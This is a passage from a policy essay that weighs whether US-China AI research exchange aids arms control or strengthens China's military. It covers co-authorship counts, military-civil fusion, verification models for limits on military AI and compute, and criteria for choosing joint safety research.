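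Haas doesn't claim that meeting all three conditions guarantees an agreement. He accepts that the distribution of power between states still limits what experts can achieve, and that shared knowledge can weaken the case for cooperation. In talks on international commodity arrangements, for example, the new consensus was that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the effort collapsed.

The theory's main arms control case also gives research exchange less support than one might expect. Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) credits an American epistemic community with a key role in creating the international understanding of nuclear arms control. Cross, summarising the case, points out that this community was domestic and still helped to bring about the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The case is good evidence that experts can influence arms control, but it does not show whether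 they need to have done research with the other side's experts.

Chinese scholars who favour expert contact differ over where it should begin. Qi wants both governments to "permit and promote joint research" by epistemic communities and to use the results in military decisions. He writes that expert dialogues have already had "tangible policy impact", though he gives no example, and he warns that recognising a common risk does not by itself break the cycle of suspicion. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, would start from the presidents' existing agreement on human control over nuclear weapons, "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation". Experts would then divide nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into separate steps, look for the risks at each one, and discuss which other strategic weapons the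 principle should cover. In Sun's plan, scientific contact helps to work out the content of a first agreement, but the agreement doesn't depend on it.

### Do ties from ordinary research carry over?

One objection is that most joint papers are ordinary computer science and have nothing to do with weapons. Two people who spend a year improving a recommendation system have no reason to discuss nuclear command. Haas's definitions strengthen the objection. He distinguishes an epistemic community from a profession, whose members may share methods and knowledge without sharing a political aim. Economists are a profession, he explains, while the followers of John Maynard Keynes could be an epistemic community. By that standard, AI researchers are a profession, and writing papers together does not make them an epistemic community.

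Supporters of this view reply that the topic of the paper hardly matters, because the scientists' acquaintance and credibility carry over to arms control. The Cold War physicists are their best example. Velikhov worked on nuclear fusion and Sagdeev ran a space institute, yet both became important voices on arms control. In July 1986 a group of American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan to set up monitoring stations around the Soviet nuclear test site. They could detect explosions with the same methods they used to study earthquakes.

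This reply is half convincing. A scientist's reputation clearly can carry over from one subject to another. But Velikhov and Sagdeev had made their reputations in Soviet science, and the contacts that von Hippel and colleagues describe came mostly from committees, visits and workshops that scientists had organised for arms control. Joint papers on fusion play no part in their account. They advise younger physicists that demonstrations and visits to key sites can attract far more attention from governments than papers do. They also took part in the success they describe, and scientists whose exchange visits led to nothing have less reason to write memoirs.

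Better evidence would come from checking whether researchers who co-wrote American-Chinese papers later joined expert dialogues, advised ministries or sat on official delegations. If research ties carry over, these researchers should have done so more often than equally senior and equally cited researchers without a co-author in the other country. The papers would have to come first, because people who meet at a dialogue may go on to write together. If most participants turned out to know each other from think tanks or government service, the claim that joint research prepares the way for agreements would look weak.

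Such a match would show only that joint research brings people into the negotiations. Haas recommends a slower method for showing that they changed anything there: identify the members of the community, establish what they believed, trace their dealings with officials over time, and ask what would probably have happened without them. For the Lima statement, that would mean finding out who drafted the sentence on nuclear weapons, whom the drafters had consulted, and whether colleagues abroad had influenced those advisers. It would also mean explaining why the American side needed the advisers' help to promise something that was already Pentagon policy.

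Yaqi Li traces the later careers of five people who passed through the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. They went on to Google DeepMind, the board of OpenAI and a Beijing social enterprise, among other places. Only one, Jade Leung, joined a government body, which was in Britain. The Centre is devoted to AI policy, so their careers can't show whether working on a joint paper on computer vision would have led anyone in the same direction.

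## The case that research exchange strengthens a rival's armed forces

Just as scientists may bring a reputation earned in ordinary research to arms control, they may bring skills learned there to weapons development. The US House Select Committee on China and some analysts who specialise in research security, the protection of research from misuse by foreign governments, believe this has been happening for years. The Hoover Institution's *Global Engagement* (2020), an early statement of their case, argued that China had "direct and largely unrestricted access to US research" and that neither the US government nor the universities were tracking it properly.

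Much AI research is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. Chinese policy makes military use more likely by tying universities to the armed forces. Researchers who work together also learn things that are never published. For example, a paper on steering a swarm of robots might include only the settings that worked, but a student who spent a year in the laboratory would also know which settings failed and why.

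*Fox in the Henhouse*, a September 2025 report by the House Select Committee on China, says that a Chinese co-author on a Pentagon project learns early where the United States is investing. It also calls research openness one-sided, since China has restricted foreign access to its own largest database of academic papers.

### Military-civil fusion

*China Defence Universities Tracker* (Joske, 2019) describes military-civil fusion as China's policy of using the civilian sector to maximise military power. *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?* (Stoff, Sava and Eads, 2026) reports that SASTIND, the state agency for the defence industry, helps to run at least 58 civilian universities. The universities closest to the arms industry are the "Seven Sons of National Defence", which answer to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. *Universities and the Chinese Defense Technology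 Workforce*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that state-owned defence companies hired 6,000 graduates from 29 leading universities in 2019. Three quarters of the companies' graduate recruits came from the Seven Sons.

The policy extends to Chinese scientists abroad. The committee cites a directive from five Chinese ministries that encourages overseas students to use foreign laboratories, equipment and funding to develop technology for China, and to file Chinese patents on their discoveries there. This suggests that the government wants more than published results.

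It is less clear how far fusion has progressed in practice. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examines which organisations win the Chinese military's AI contracts. Of the fifteen most successful, eleven were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties, and the Seven Sons were among the top winners. An ordinary Chinese computer science department is therefore unlikely to supply the military directly, though it may train people who later work for a supplier.

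### Counting the joint papers

The US House Select Committee on China searched for papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon funding or support and involved a partner in China. It found about 1,400. In more than 700 of them, just over half, a partner belonged to what the committee calls China's defence research and industrial base, though its press release put the figure at about 800. The committee's report *Containment Breach* repeated the search for papers that acknowledged US Department of Energy funding or support. It found about 4,350 over the same two years, again with roughly half involving defence-linked partners.

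These numbers depend heavily on what counts as a link. The committee counts military units, the Seven Sons, seven more universities with ties to the arms industry, defence laboratories, state-owned arms companies and the security services. It also counts every university that SASTIND helps to run, including large general universities such as Shanghai Jiao Tong and Sun Yat-sen. A share of one half could mean that American researchers are drawn to military partners, or that about half of China's research in these fields is done at institutions with such ties. To tell which, one would need to know what share of all Chinese research in the same fields comes from the listed institutions.

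MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, takes the military risk seriously but sees the same difficulty. Its paper *Europe's research dilemma* points out that most Chinese research organisations now have ties to the military or the security services, so checking the institution alone cannot separate risky projects from harmless ones.

Stoff and colleagues used a much narrower definition, counting only laboratories that China itself designates as defence laboratories. They listed more than 200 candidates under all their Chinese and English names, then searched a publication database for papers from January 2019 to July 2025 that had one author at such a laboratory and another in the United States. They left out papers with more than 15 authors, assuming that the Americans on those papers had probably had little contact with the Chinese laboratory. After checking each laboratory's status,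 they were left with 1,793 papers from 45 laboratories, and 313 of those papers credited federal funding. Stoff's earlier count, which covered all Chinese institutions that belong to the military or support defence research, came to about 27,000 papers, fifteen times as many.

Even the narrow list involves judgement. The laboratory with the most papers, 285 of the 1,793, works on powder metallurgy at Central South University. Stoff and colleagues concede that China does not appear to acknowledge it publicly as a defence laboratory, but they include it on other evidence, some of it strong. In 2019, for instance, the laboratory stated on its website that it had supplied materials for "strategic weapons", a phrase it has since removed. Only two of the 45 laboratories have "defence" in any English version of their names, so an American partner could easily have missed the connection.

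The sums of money have received more attention than they deserve. Stoff and colleagues' figure of $943.5 million is the full value, as far as public records show, of the grants that the 313 papers acknowledge. Nearly 72% of it comes from the National Science Foundation, which funds whole research centres for years at a time. If one member of a centre credits the centre's grant in a single paper written with a Chinese partner, the total rises by the entire grant.

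The two American counts also come from overlapping teams. Stoff and Eads supplied data or software to the committee, and COGR, an association of American research universities, notes that one of the three authors is a lead investigator for the committee.

Research from outside this circle confirms that joint work with Chinese military institutions exists, but suggests that it makes up a smaller share of the total. A group of European news organisations examined 350,000 scientific publications and found 2,994 (less than 1%) that European universities had produced with Chinese military universities since 2000, according to NL Times' *European universities partnered with Chinese military on 3,000 studies in two decades* (2022). For 2,210 of them, the partner was the National University of Defense Technology, which is part of the armed forces, so the military link is clear.

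Most of this evidence is not specifically about AI. The three laboratories that account for a third of Stoff and colleagues' papers develop materials for military aircraft and missiles. MERICS (2023) is the better source on AI. It identified nearly 37,000 joint European-Chinese AI papers from 2017 to 2022, then filtered them by sensitive keywords, such as "deepfake", and by whether a Chinese partner was part of the military or linked to it. One of the papers it selected, from 2020, uses deep learning to identify encrypted internet traffic in real time. It was written by researchers at a Chinese military university, a civilian institute in Luoyang and a university of applied sciences in Finland. Censors and signals intelligence units could use such a method.

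### One paper from the committee's list

The first case study in *Fox in the Henhouse* is a 2025 paper on decision-making under uncertainty. According to the committee, some of the paper's authors worked at Arizona State and the University of Texas at Austin, and the others at Shanghai Jiao Tong and at Beihang, one of the Seven Sons. The US Navy helped fund the paper through a grant for planning the missions of drone swarms under attack.

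The paper is almost certainly *On the Detection of Markov Decision Processes* by Duan, Savas and colleagues (2021), which they had posted online more than three years earlier. A Markov decision process is a model of a situation in which someone chooses actions whose results depend on chance. Duan and colleagues ask which actions will reveal the true model when several could describe the same situation.

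In one of Duan and colleagues' examples, an online shop is trying to identify what type of customer it is serving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that campers buy a recommended tent 80% of the time and everyone else 20% of the time, while both groups buy recommended bread equally often. The shop can then identify campers by repeatedly recommending tents, but not by recommending bread. The paper measures this difference with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 1 when two models predict exactly the same observations and falls towards 0 as they become easier to tell apart. To calculate it, one multiplies each outcome's probabilities under the two models, takes the square root of each product, and adds the results. For one tent recommendation, that gives √(0.8 × 0.2) + √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.8. If the purchases are independent, twenty recommendations give 0.8 to the twentieth power, or about 0.01.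 The chance of a wrong answer shrinks to zero exactly when the coefficient does. Duan and colleagues contribute a test of whether any plan of action can bring the coefficient to zero, and a fast algorithm for finding such a plan.

The committee says the framework has direct uses in autonomous systems, electronic warfare and cyber defence. That is plausible, since Duan and colleagues mention detecting intruders in a network. They also mention medical decisions and product recommendations, so the research is clearly dual-use, and it is impossible to tell from the mathematics which use will come first.

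But this case is weak evidence of a leak. Anyone could read the December 2021 version for free. Its five authors worked in Texas, Arizona and Oxford at the time, and none gave an address in China. An Army grant that the committee connects with the paper began in August 2023, twenty months after the main results were public. The most likely explanation for the Chinese addresses in 2025 is that some of the authors had changed jobs before the journal version appeared. COGR raises this objection to both American counts, since publication takes so long that an author's listed institution may not be where the author did the research. Nobody has published an estimate of how many of the 700 papers are like this one.

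If that explanation is right, the case still supports part of the committee's argument. Researchers trained in American and British laboratories would now be using that training at universities with ties to the Chinese military. But they would have brought the knowledge with them when they moved, and a ban on joint papers would not have prevented that.

### Skills that travel with people

The committee's best evidence concerns long relationships rather than single papers. Around 2019 a Duke University professor set up a joint laboratory with Northwestern Polytechnical University, another of the Seven Sons. He is an expert on how air flow bends and shakes aircraft structures, which matters greatly for hypersonic missiles. Two of his Chinese partners had studied with him at Duke, one as a visiting scholar in 2013 and the other from 2009 to 2015. Both teach at Northwestern Polytechnical and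 have worked on Chinese defence projects. Several of those projects have "XXX" in place of a word in their titles, which the committee takes as a sign of classified work.

A count of papers can't show this kind of transfer, in which a researcher trains for years and does military research afterwards or at the same time. It is less clear what the training added, because the visiting scholar already had a post at Northwestern Polytechnical and a connection to a defence laboratory before he came to Duke. The committee says only that the know-how was "likely" diverted to China's military, and it does not trace any particular technique to a weapon.

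In another case, the committee obtained documents, which it attributes to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, about an American professor's twelve-year partnership with Wuhan University of Technology. According to the documents, the partnership was "leading China to develop new materials and technologies" for advanced weapons. Officials have good reason to exaggerate a foreign partnership's achievements, but they would not normally invent a military purpose for it. This is about as direct as public evidence gets on whether joint research has ever helped China's defence industry. However, it concerns alloys and composites, and nothing comparable has come to light for AI.

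### What China would have learned anyway

To show that exchange strengthened the Chinese military, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Much of the research would have been published anyway, because American policy since 1985 has been to leave the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and researchers mostly want to publish. The House Select Committee on China's *From Ph.D. to PLA* replies that "fundamental" describes an intention to publish and does not make the research safe. That is true, but it is a stronger argument against publication than against co-authorship. If a dangerous result is going to be published, excluding Chinese co-authors only delays China's access to it until publication and withholds whatever knowledge the paper leaves out.

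Much AI technology spreads without joint research because it is available online. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* analyses papers from the NeurIPS conference and finds the transformer, the Google design behind today's language models, in 292 papers with authors at Chinese institutions. Of those papers, 106 made significant use of Meta's Llama models.

The argument also assumes that the United States has more to teach than to learn, which was a safer assumption in 2005 than it is now. China publishes more AI research than the United States, Britain and the European Union combined, as Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* reports. In the WIRED analysis, 63 papers with American authors used Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Evidence from patents is contradictory. Stanford SCCEI's *China Leads the World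 in AI Patents* concludes that China still learns more from America, whereas the citation counts in Stanford's AI Index point the other way. At the least, skills now flow in both directions. (Whether a narrower gap would make the race itself more dangerous is a separate question.)

The American gains are harder to measure, partly because the people counting papers were looking for losses. AlShebli and colleagues found that joint AI papers have more impact, which suggests that both sides get better science out of them. Probasco and Toney (2024), in *A Quantitative Assessment of Department of Defense S&T Publication Collaborations*, explain that the Pentagon spends over half of its basic research budget on universities at home and abroad to avoid technological surprises. They examined 136,008 papers by authors at the Pentagon's own laboratories and affiliated centres from 2000 to 2021, and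 found that China was the fourth most frequent foreign partner, counting the European Union as one. Joint papers with China have declined since 2019. An American who works with a Chinese laboratory for years presumably also learns what it can do, but no public study has tried to compare that with what the laboratory gained.

In *The Seven Sons of National Defense*, Dan Murphy of Harvard says he thinks the benefits are large enough that American universities should be cautious with these seven institutions but not shun them. That is a minority view in Washington, where the committee's findings have already led to new limits on Pentagon research funding.

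Cutting ties may also achieve less than its supporters hope, because Chinese researchers can find other partners. Lu and Xiao (2025), in *The impact of Economic Sanctions towards China-US Scientific Collaboration*, followed the Seven Sons' publications over about twenty years. Papers with American partners rose from 2007 to 2019, then fell sharply as Washington added the universities to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Papers with other Chinese institutions and with partners in countries such as France and Russia kept growing until 2023. The pandemic can't easily explain why only papers with American partners fell. The results are preliminary, and Lu and Xiao have not yet tried to isolate the effect of the blacklist. The results also don't show whether the new partners were as good as the old ones. If American laboratories have skills that nobody else can teach, the blacklist may have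 deprived the Seven Sons of expertise that a count of papers doesn't measure.

### The nuclear comparison

The closest thing to a statistical test comes from nuclear energy, where governments have long helped one another with civilian technology that also has a military use. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a nuclear weapons programme and to acquire a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training nuclear scientists, the form of nuclear aid most like research exchange, raised the likelihood. Fuhrmann concluded that no such assistance is "proliferation-proof".

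A correlation like this may arise because a government that already wants the option of a bomb has good reason to ask for reactors and training. In that case, the ambition came before the help. Fuhrmann's journal printed responses to his article from four scholars, along with his reply, in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010).

A later article in the same journal, Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), compared countries with and without nuclear energy programmes and found that those with one had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Miller accepts that an energy programme makes a country technically more capable of building a bomb, but argues that it also makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect and strengthens the threat of sanctions, because foreign suppliers have something to withhold. This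 more reassuring finding doesn't strictly contradict Fuhrmann's, because Fuhrmann counted agreements and Miller looked at energy programmes.

Miller's reasons not to worry apply poorly to AI. Joint papers don't bring inspections, and a country that can replace its American co-authors has little to fear from losing them. Fuhrmann's finding about training and security threats fits the rivalry between the United States and China better. But he was explaining why countries start weapons programmes, and China already has a military AI programme. Joint research could only speed up or improve that programme, and the nuclear data can't be used to estimate by how much. Nuclear agreements may also supply reactors and fuel, which a country can't download as it can published research.

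## The case that agreements depend on interests and verification, not on contact

Many specialists in arms control doubt that research exchange much affects whether governments reach agreements, although both its supporters and its critics assume it has large effects. In their view, two rivals limit a weapon when both gain from the limit and each can check that the other is keeping to it. Diplomats can then make a deal even if the two countries' scientists have never met, but joint papers won't help if either condition is missing.

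*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) is a blunt version of this view. Dodge and Hochberg call the British disarmament campaigner Philip Noel-Baker's belief that scientists and engineers had made all nations "one society" "quite obviously nonsense", because no invention can erase deep political differences. They expect China to join an AI agreement only if its leaders see an advantage in it, and then to cheat while American law makes American firms comply. Dodge's institute, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), likewise doubts that hostile states will limit weapons they need for their political goals. That is too sweeping, since the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles in 1987. If China is likely to cheat, inspections are one response, but Dodge and Hochberg reply that nobody can verify limits on AI. Much of their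 case therefore depends on whether verification is possible.

Sceptics can also explain why scientific visits and treaties so often appear together. When relations improve, governments grant visas, pay for joint projects and open negotiations at about the same time. The visits may come before the treaty without causing it. This explanation is an inference that apparently nobody has tested by comparing when contact grew and when relations improved across many rivalries. It fits expert visits that need official permission better than ordinary research, since the number of joint American and Chinese AI papers kept increasing in the 2010s even as relations got worse.

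Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* gives a political explanation of arms control that doesn't require relations to improve first. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only slightly more common than wars between states. When a rival's domestic politics change, she argues, its opponent becomes less sure that the rival is still hostile. It may then risk an agreement if it can monitor the rival closely. In September 1987, three months before the two countries signed the missile treaty, Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. If Vaynman is right, governments can reach agreements without scientists creating trust first.

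Shared danger may not be enough to start negotiations either. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger doubts that even the Cold War's false alarms made governments much more willing to limit weapons.

### Openness and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why rivals seldom negotiate the outcome they expect an arms race to produce, even though doing so could save them money. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a government could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere. They set out to explain why governments refuse such inspections.

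In their model, one state might arm and a second state offers it concessions for not doing so. The second state can also respond to arming with a build-up of its own or an attack. A deal holds only if the first state expects to lose at least as much by cheating as it gains. Leaving aside the lower value that people put on future benefits, the condition is:

(*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*) × *S* ≥ *p* × *G* − *c*

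*p* is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon in a given period, and *q* is the chance that monitors catch an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the largest reward the second state can offer. *G* is how much better off the cheating state would be with the weapon than if it were caught and punished, and *c* is the cost of the effort. The bracket on the left is the chance that the rival finds out, since a finished weapon does not stay secret in this model.

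With invented values of *S* = 10, *G* = 50, *c* = 1 and *p* = 0.1, monitors must catch at least a third of unfinished efforts. If faster conversion of civilian factories raises *p* to 0.2, they must catch about 88%.

A deal therefore needs a minimum of openness, which satellites and spies can sometimes provide without the other side's help. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 40% of 128 arms control agreements have no provisions for oversight, perhaps partly because governments can check on each other without mentioning it in a treaty.

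If spying is not enough, the first state has to admit inspectors or sensors, which may reveal more than whether it is complying. Inspectors who visit a base to look for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. If the inspecting state learns enough, it gains more by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the deal. The inspected state can therefore safely allow only so much openness, and a deal is possible only if that is enough to show compliance. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections leaked nothing useful, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting the weapon and however little they trusted each other.

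Their historical cases fit this reasoning well. Between the world wars, spies could easily see a battleship under construction, so the naval powers agreed to limit large warships without requiring inspections. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces would have required inspections. Britain objected to inspections, partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were.

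Iraq had no banned weapons left before the American invasion of 2003, yet it obstructed inspections. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

The 1987 missile treaty shows how the conflict can ease. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept the same from Soviet inspectors. It later proposed close monitoring of a single missile factory, with a sensor that would identify banned missiles without revealing details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the danger, concluding that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Deciding how much openness is safe is therefore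 partly a political judgement. That makes the theory harder to test, because anyone who knows that a negotiation failed can easily conclude that inspection was too risky. Coe and Vaynman guard against this by citing what officials wrote at the time.

### Dual-use technology

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make this conflict worst. They look at how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and at how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and they will see more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used. Vaynman and Volpe classify 24 weapons technologies this way, some of which changed category over time.

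| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Long-range missiles since 1970: limits that satellites could check | Warships and combat aircraft: limits with restricted inspections or none |
| **Military and civilian versions look alike** | Nuclear technology: limits with intrusive inspections | Drones since 2006, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970: no arms control agreements |

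Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right of this table the "dead zone". Of the five technologies they place there, only biotechnology has an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system.

Long-range missiles became easier to limit when they began to look different from space rockets. A proposed freeze failed in the 1960s, when the Soviet Union launched missiles and space rockets from similar pads. By the early 1970s it kept its missiles in underground silos, which American satellites could recognise. Anti-satellite weapons became harder to limit as civilian spacecraft gained similar abilities. In talks on these weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviet side wanted to ban the US Space Shuttle, since a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to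 find a way for the Soviets to verify this.

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone. This is a forecast, because their data exclude technologies that serve only as components of weapons or make other weapons work better, and most military AI fits that description. But their reasoning carries over easily, since military and civilian AI can run the same code on the same chips. They suggest restricting how governments use such technologies instead of which ones they possess. Under such restrictions, however, other states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

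### Three possible agreements

To verify a ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions, inspectors would have to follow the whole chain from warning sensors to launch order and establish that no order can go out without a human decision. But the report on Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons*, held in July 2026, warns that an official who approves a recommendation may have only nominal control if AI has selected the information and left no time to think. Inspectors would therefore also need to watch exercises and time the decisions. They would learn which sensors the rival depends on, how it authenticates orders and how long its leaders need to respond, all of which would be useful to an enemy planning a surprise attack.

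A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons may hardly need inspection. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand a launch decision to a machine. If so, governments have little temptation to cheat and need to disclose almost nothing. That would explain why Biden and Xi could affirm human control over nuclear use in 2024 without any means of checking. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments have found automatic launch fairly easy to disavow, though they have not formally committed themselves. But such a promise changes little, because neither side wanted to break it. Limits on AI in early warning would restrict something armed forces want, and verifying them would require dangerous inspections.

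A drone that a pilot steers and one that picks its own targets can be the same machine with different software. To verify a limit on autonomous drones, inspectors would have to visit factories, examine drones in service and read their code. They would also need to know what software each drone could load later, because an update could turn a permitted drone into a banned one after the inspectors left.

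Vaynman and Volpe consider what factory inspections would reveal in the simpler case of a limit on armed drones. Even at a civilian plant, inspectors could learn about the country's capacity to build military drones, which would help an enemy choose targets for bombing or sabotage. They might also discover trade secrets, such as the design of advanced power systems. If the limit covered autonomy, inspectors would see how the software recognises a tank, and therefore how to fool it.

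A rule on conduct, such as no attack without human approval, would not require factory visits. But the wreckage from an attack may not show whether a person or a program chose the target. By Bessent's account, the Shenzhen understanding is a rule of this kind, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it will work.

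Wan and colleagues would rather have willing states write a treaty without waiting for the major powers, as they did with cluster munitions. That treaty has 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China haven't signed. Wan and colleagues argue that it has still damaged the reputation of states that use the weapons. But the missing signatures matter more for the rivalry between Washington and Beijing.

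**A cap on military computing.** Large data centres are easier to find than software because they need buildings, power and cooling. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report on six layers of verification, stresses that finding a data centre does not establish what it is used for, and that some data centres may be hidden or dispersed.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a milder agreement, under which both countries would declare and monitor every AI training run above a certain size. A monitor might want to know how many chips each site has, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and what the training job involves. These details could reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. They could also expose how a company organises its most valuable process. A cap on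 military computing alone would be harder to verify, because inspectors would also have to work out which jobs belonged to the armed forces.

Limiting all large-scale training would avoid that problem. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose such an agreement, led by the United States and China, to prevent the premature development of AI far more capable than humans. But much of the burden would fall on civilian users. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the period between the world wars, a ban on making any motor vehicles, which would have made armies easier to limit but also deprived the civilian economy of vehicles. Any cap on training would also become less effective over time, since better algorithms can produce more capable models with the same computing power. And it would not stop an army from using models it already had.

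### Can scientists change what is feasible?

Supporters of research exchange can accept nearly all of this reasoning and still think contact matters. How much an inspection reveals depends on the method, and scientists can invent better methods, as they did with seismic monitoring of nuclear tests. For AI, Daley describes chips that could use cryptography to report how they have been used without disclosing the training process. It is still unknown whether such a system would withstand a hostile government. Chinese and Western researchers have begun to study the options together, for example in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). In their 2025 paper on US-China collaboration, Camp and Bachman, of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, say they want more scientists in expert dialogues to identify technical problems and solutions.

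One country can invent a verification method by itself, as the United States did with its missile sensor. But the inspected country must be sure that the device isn't spying on it, and the inspecting country must be sure that nobody has tampered with it. Neither will take the other's word, so it would help if specialists from both countries had tested the device together. This is a good argument for joint work on sensors and secure chips, though not for ordinary joint papers.

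Sceptics can answer that better verification methods help only if both governments want a limit. Daley, who favours joint testing, accepts that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. A government that expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance has reason to refuse even an inspection that would expose no secrets. Governments also decide how much doubt they will tolerate. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven, but seismologists had set neither number. Daley adds that better analysis can make agreement harder, because the AI tools that detect violations can also extract secrets from harmless-looking data.

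If the sceptics are right, we would expect agreements to follow changes in leadership, interests or spying technology, whether or not scientists have been in contact. Agreements would be most common where rivals can check compliance from outside or have little wish to cheat. If the supporters of exchange are right, we would expect scientists to develop methods together before their governments are ready to agree, and negotiators to adopt them later. A government that refused inspections because they revealed too much would also become more willing to accept them once a new method reveals less. If it still refuses, fear of leaks was probably not the real obstacle.

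The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons by the United States and China fits the sceptics' expectations. But the two governments have not publicly tried to negotiate inspections of any military AI system, so it is unclear whether better inspection methods would change their positions.

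## The case for cooperating only on safety and verification research

Even people who doubt that scientific contact produces agreements can see the use of scientists inventing better inspection methods. This suggests a middle position between keeping all research exchange and ending it, in which rivals decide whether to cooperate on each subject based on how much harm the joint work could do. For example, American and Chinese researchers might study together how to verify a limit on computing, but not how to steer a drone swarm.

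American and Chinese nuclear experts have worked this way for years. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a programme that Stanford University ran with Chinese agencies from 2014 to 2020 on dangers that both countries wanted to reduce, such as nuclear and radiological terrorism. Cooperation on narrow subjects can also continue when political relations are bad. NTI (2026), an American non-profit, reports that competition between the two governments has derailed their official engagement on nuclear security, but NTI's experts still met Chinese counterparts near Beijing in July 2026 to discuss the subject.

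### Four risks and four kinds of research

Bucknall and colleagues give the fullest account of how to choose AI safety subjects for joint research. The 22 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, and one of the two lead authors works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises meetings with Chinese scholars. Bucknall and colleagues think the usual security checks pay too little attention to the technology itself. A university may look up a partner's military ties and consult an export control list without asking what the joint work could reveal or make possible.

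They weigh four risks:

1. The work may advance dangerous abilities for everyone, because some methods that make a model safer also make it more capable.
2. It may help the rival more than oneself, which mainly worries whichever country is ahead.
3. It may expose sensitive information. Two countries can't study in detail what an AI cyberattack would do to their networks without describing the networks to each other.
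4. It may give a partner openings to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides will use.

They then assess four kinds of research against these risks: methods for verifying claims about AI, shared protocols, shared infrastructure such as computers and software, and evaluations (tests of what a model can do). The table summarizes their reasoning.

| | Advances dangerous abilities | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Gives openings to do harm |
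|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification methods** | Unlikely if they only confirm known facts | Unlikely for the same reason | Possible, through details of chips and sites | Possible, through hidden backdoors |
| **Protocols** | Unlikely, since they record existing knowledge | Minimal | Avoidable | No direct openings, but states may bend standards to suit themselves |
| **Infrastructure** | Possible, though the added effect may be small | Unlikely to go unnoticed | Depends on the system | Considerable, through misuse and tampering |
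| **Evaluations** | Mostly indirect | Possible if testers share ways to get the best performance | Likely for weapons-related abilities | Depends on access to the models |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols less difficult for rivals to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations, but they don't advise against any of the four areas. They leave the specific benefits of each area to later research, so an area can look suitable for cooperation in their analysis because joint work on it would change very little.

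### Checking a declared training run

Suppose two governments agree to declare every training run that uses more than 10²⁵ calculations. One of them reports a run on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, which ran for 30 days at 40% of capacity. Multiplying these invented figures (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2.6 million seconds × 0.4) gives about 10²⁵, right at the threshold. The other government needs to confirm the number of chips and how heavily they ran, but it doesn't need to know how the model works.

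Verification poses little risk of spreading dangerous abilities because the inspector only tests a claim the developer has already made. This also applies to training data. A verifier receives both the model and a dataset and confirms or refutes the claim that the model was trained on that dataset, rather than investigating what data the model learned from. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so both sides knew beforehand how much the cameras would show.

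Verification research poses a greater risk to secrets, but most of that risk comes from carrying out inspections, and researchers can develop a method long before anyone uses it at a secret site. Some could presumably do this on chips that both countries already own. But a check built into the hardware may require detailed knowledge of a rival's chips. A few proposed devices might avoid this problem because they would work with any chip.

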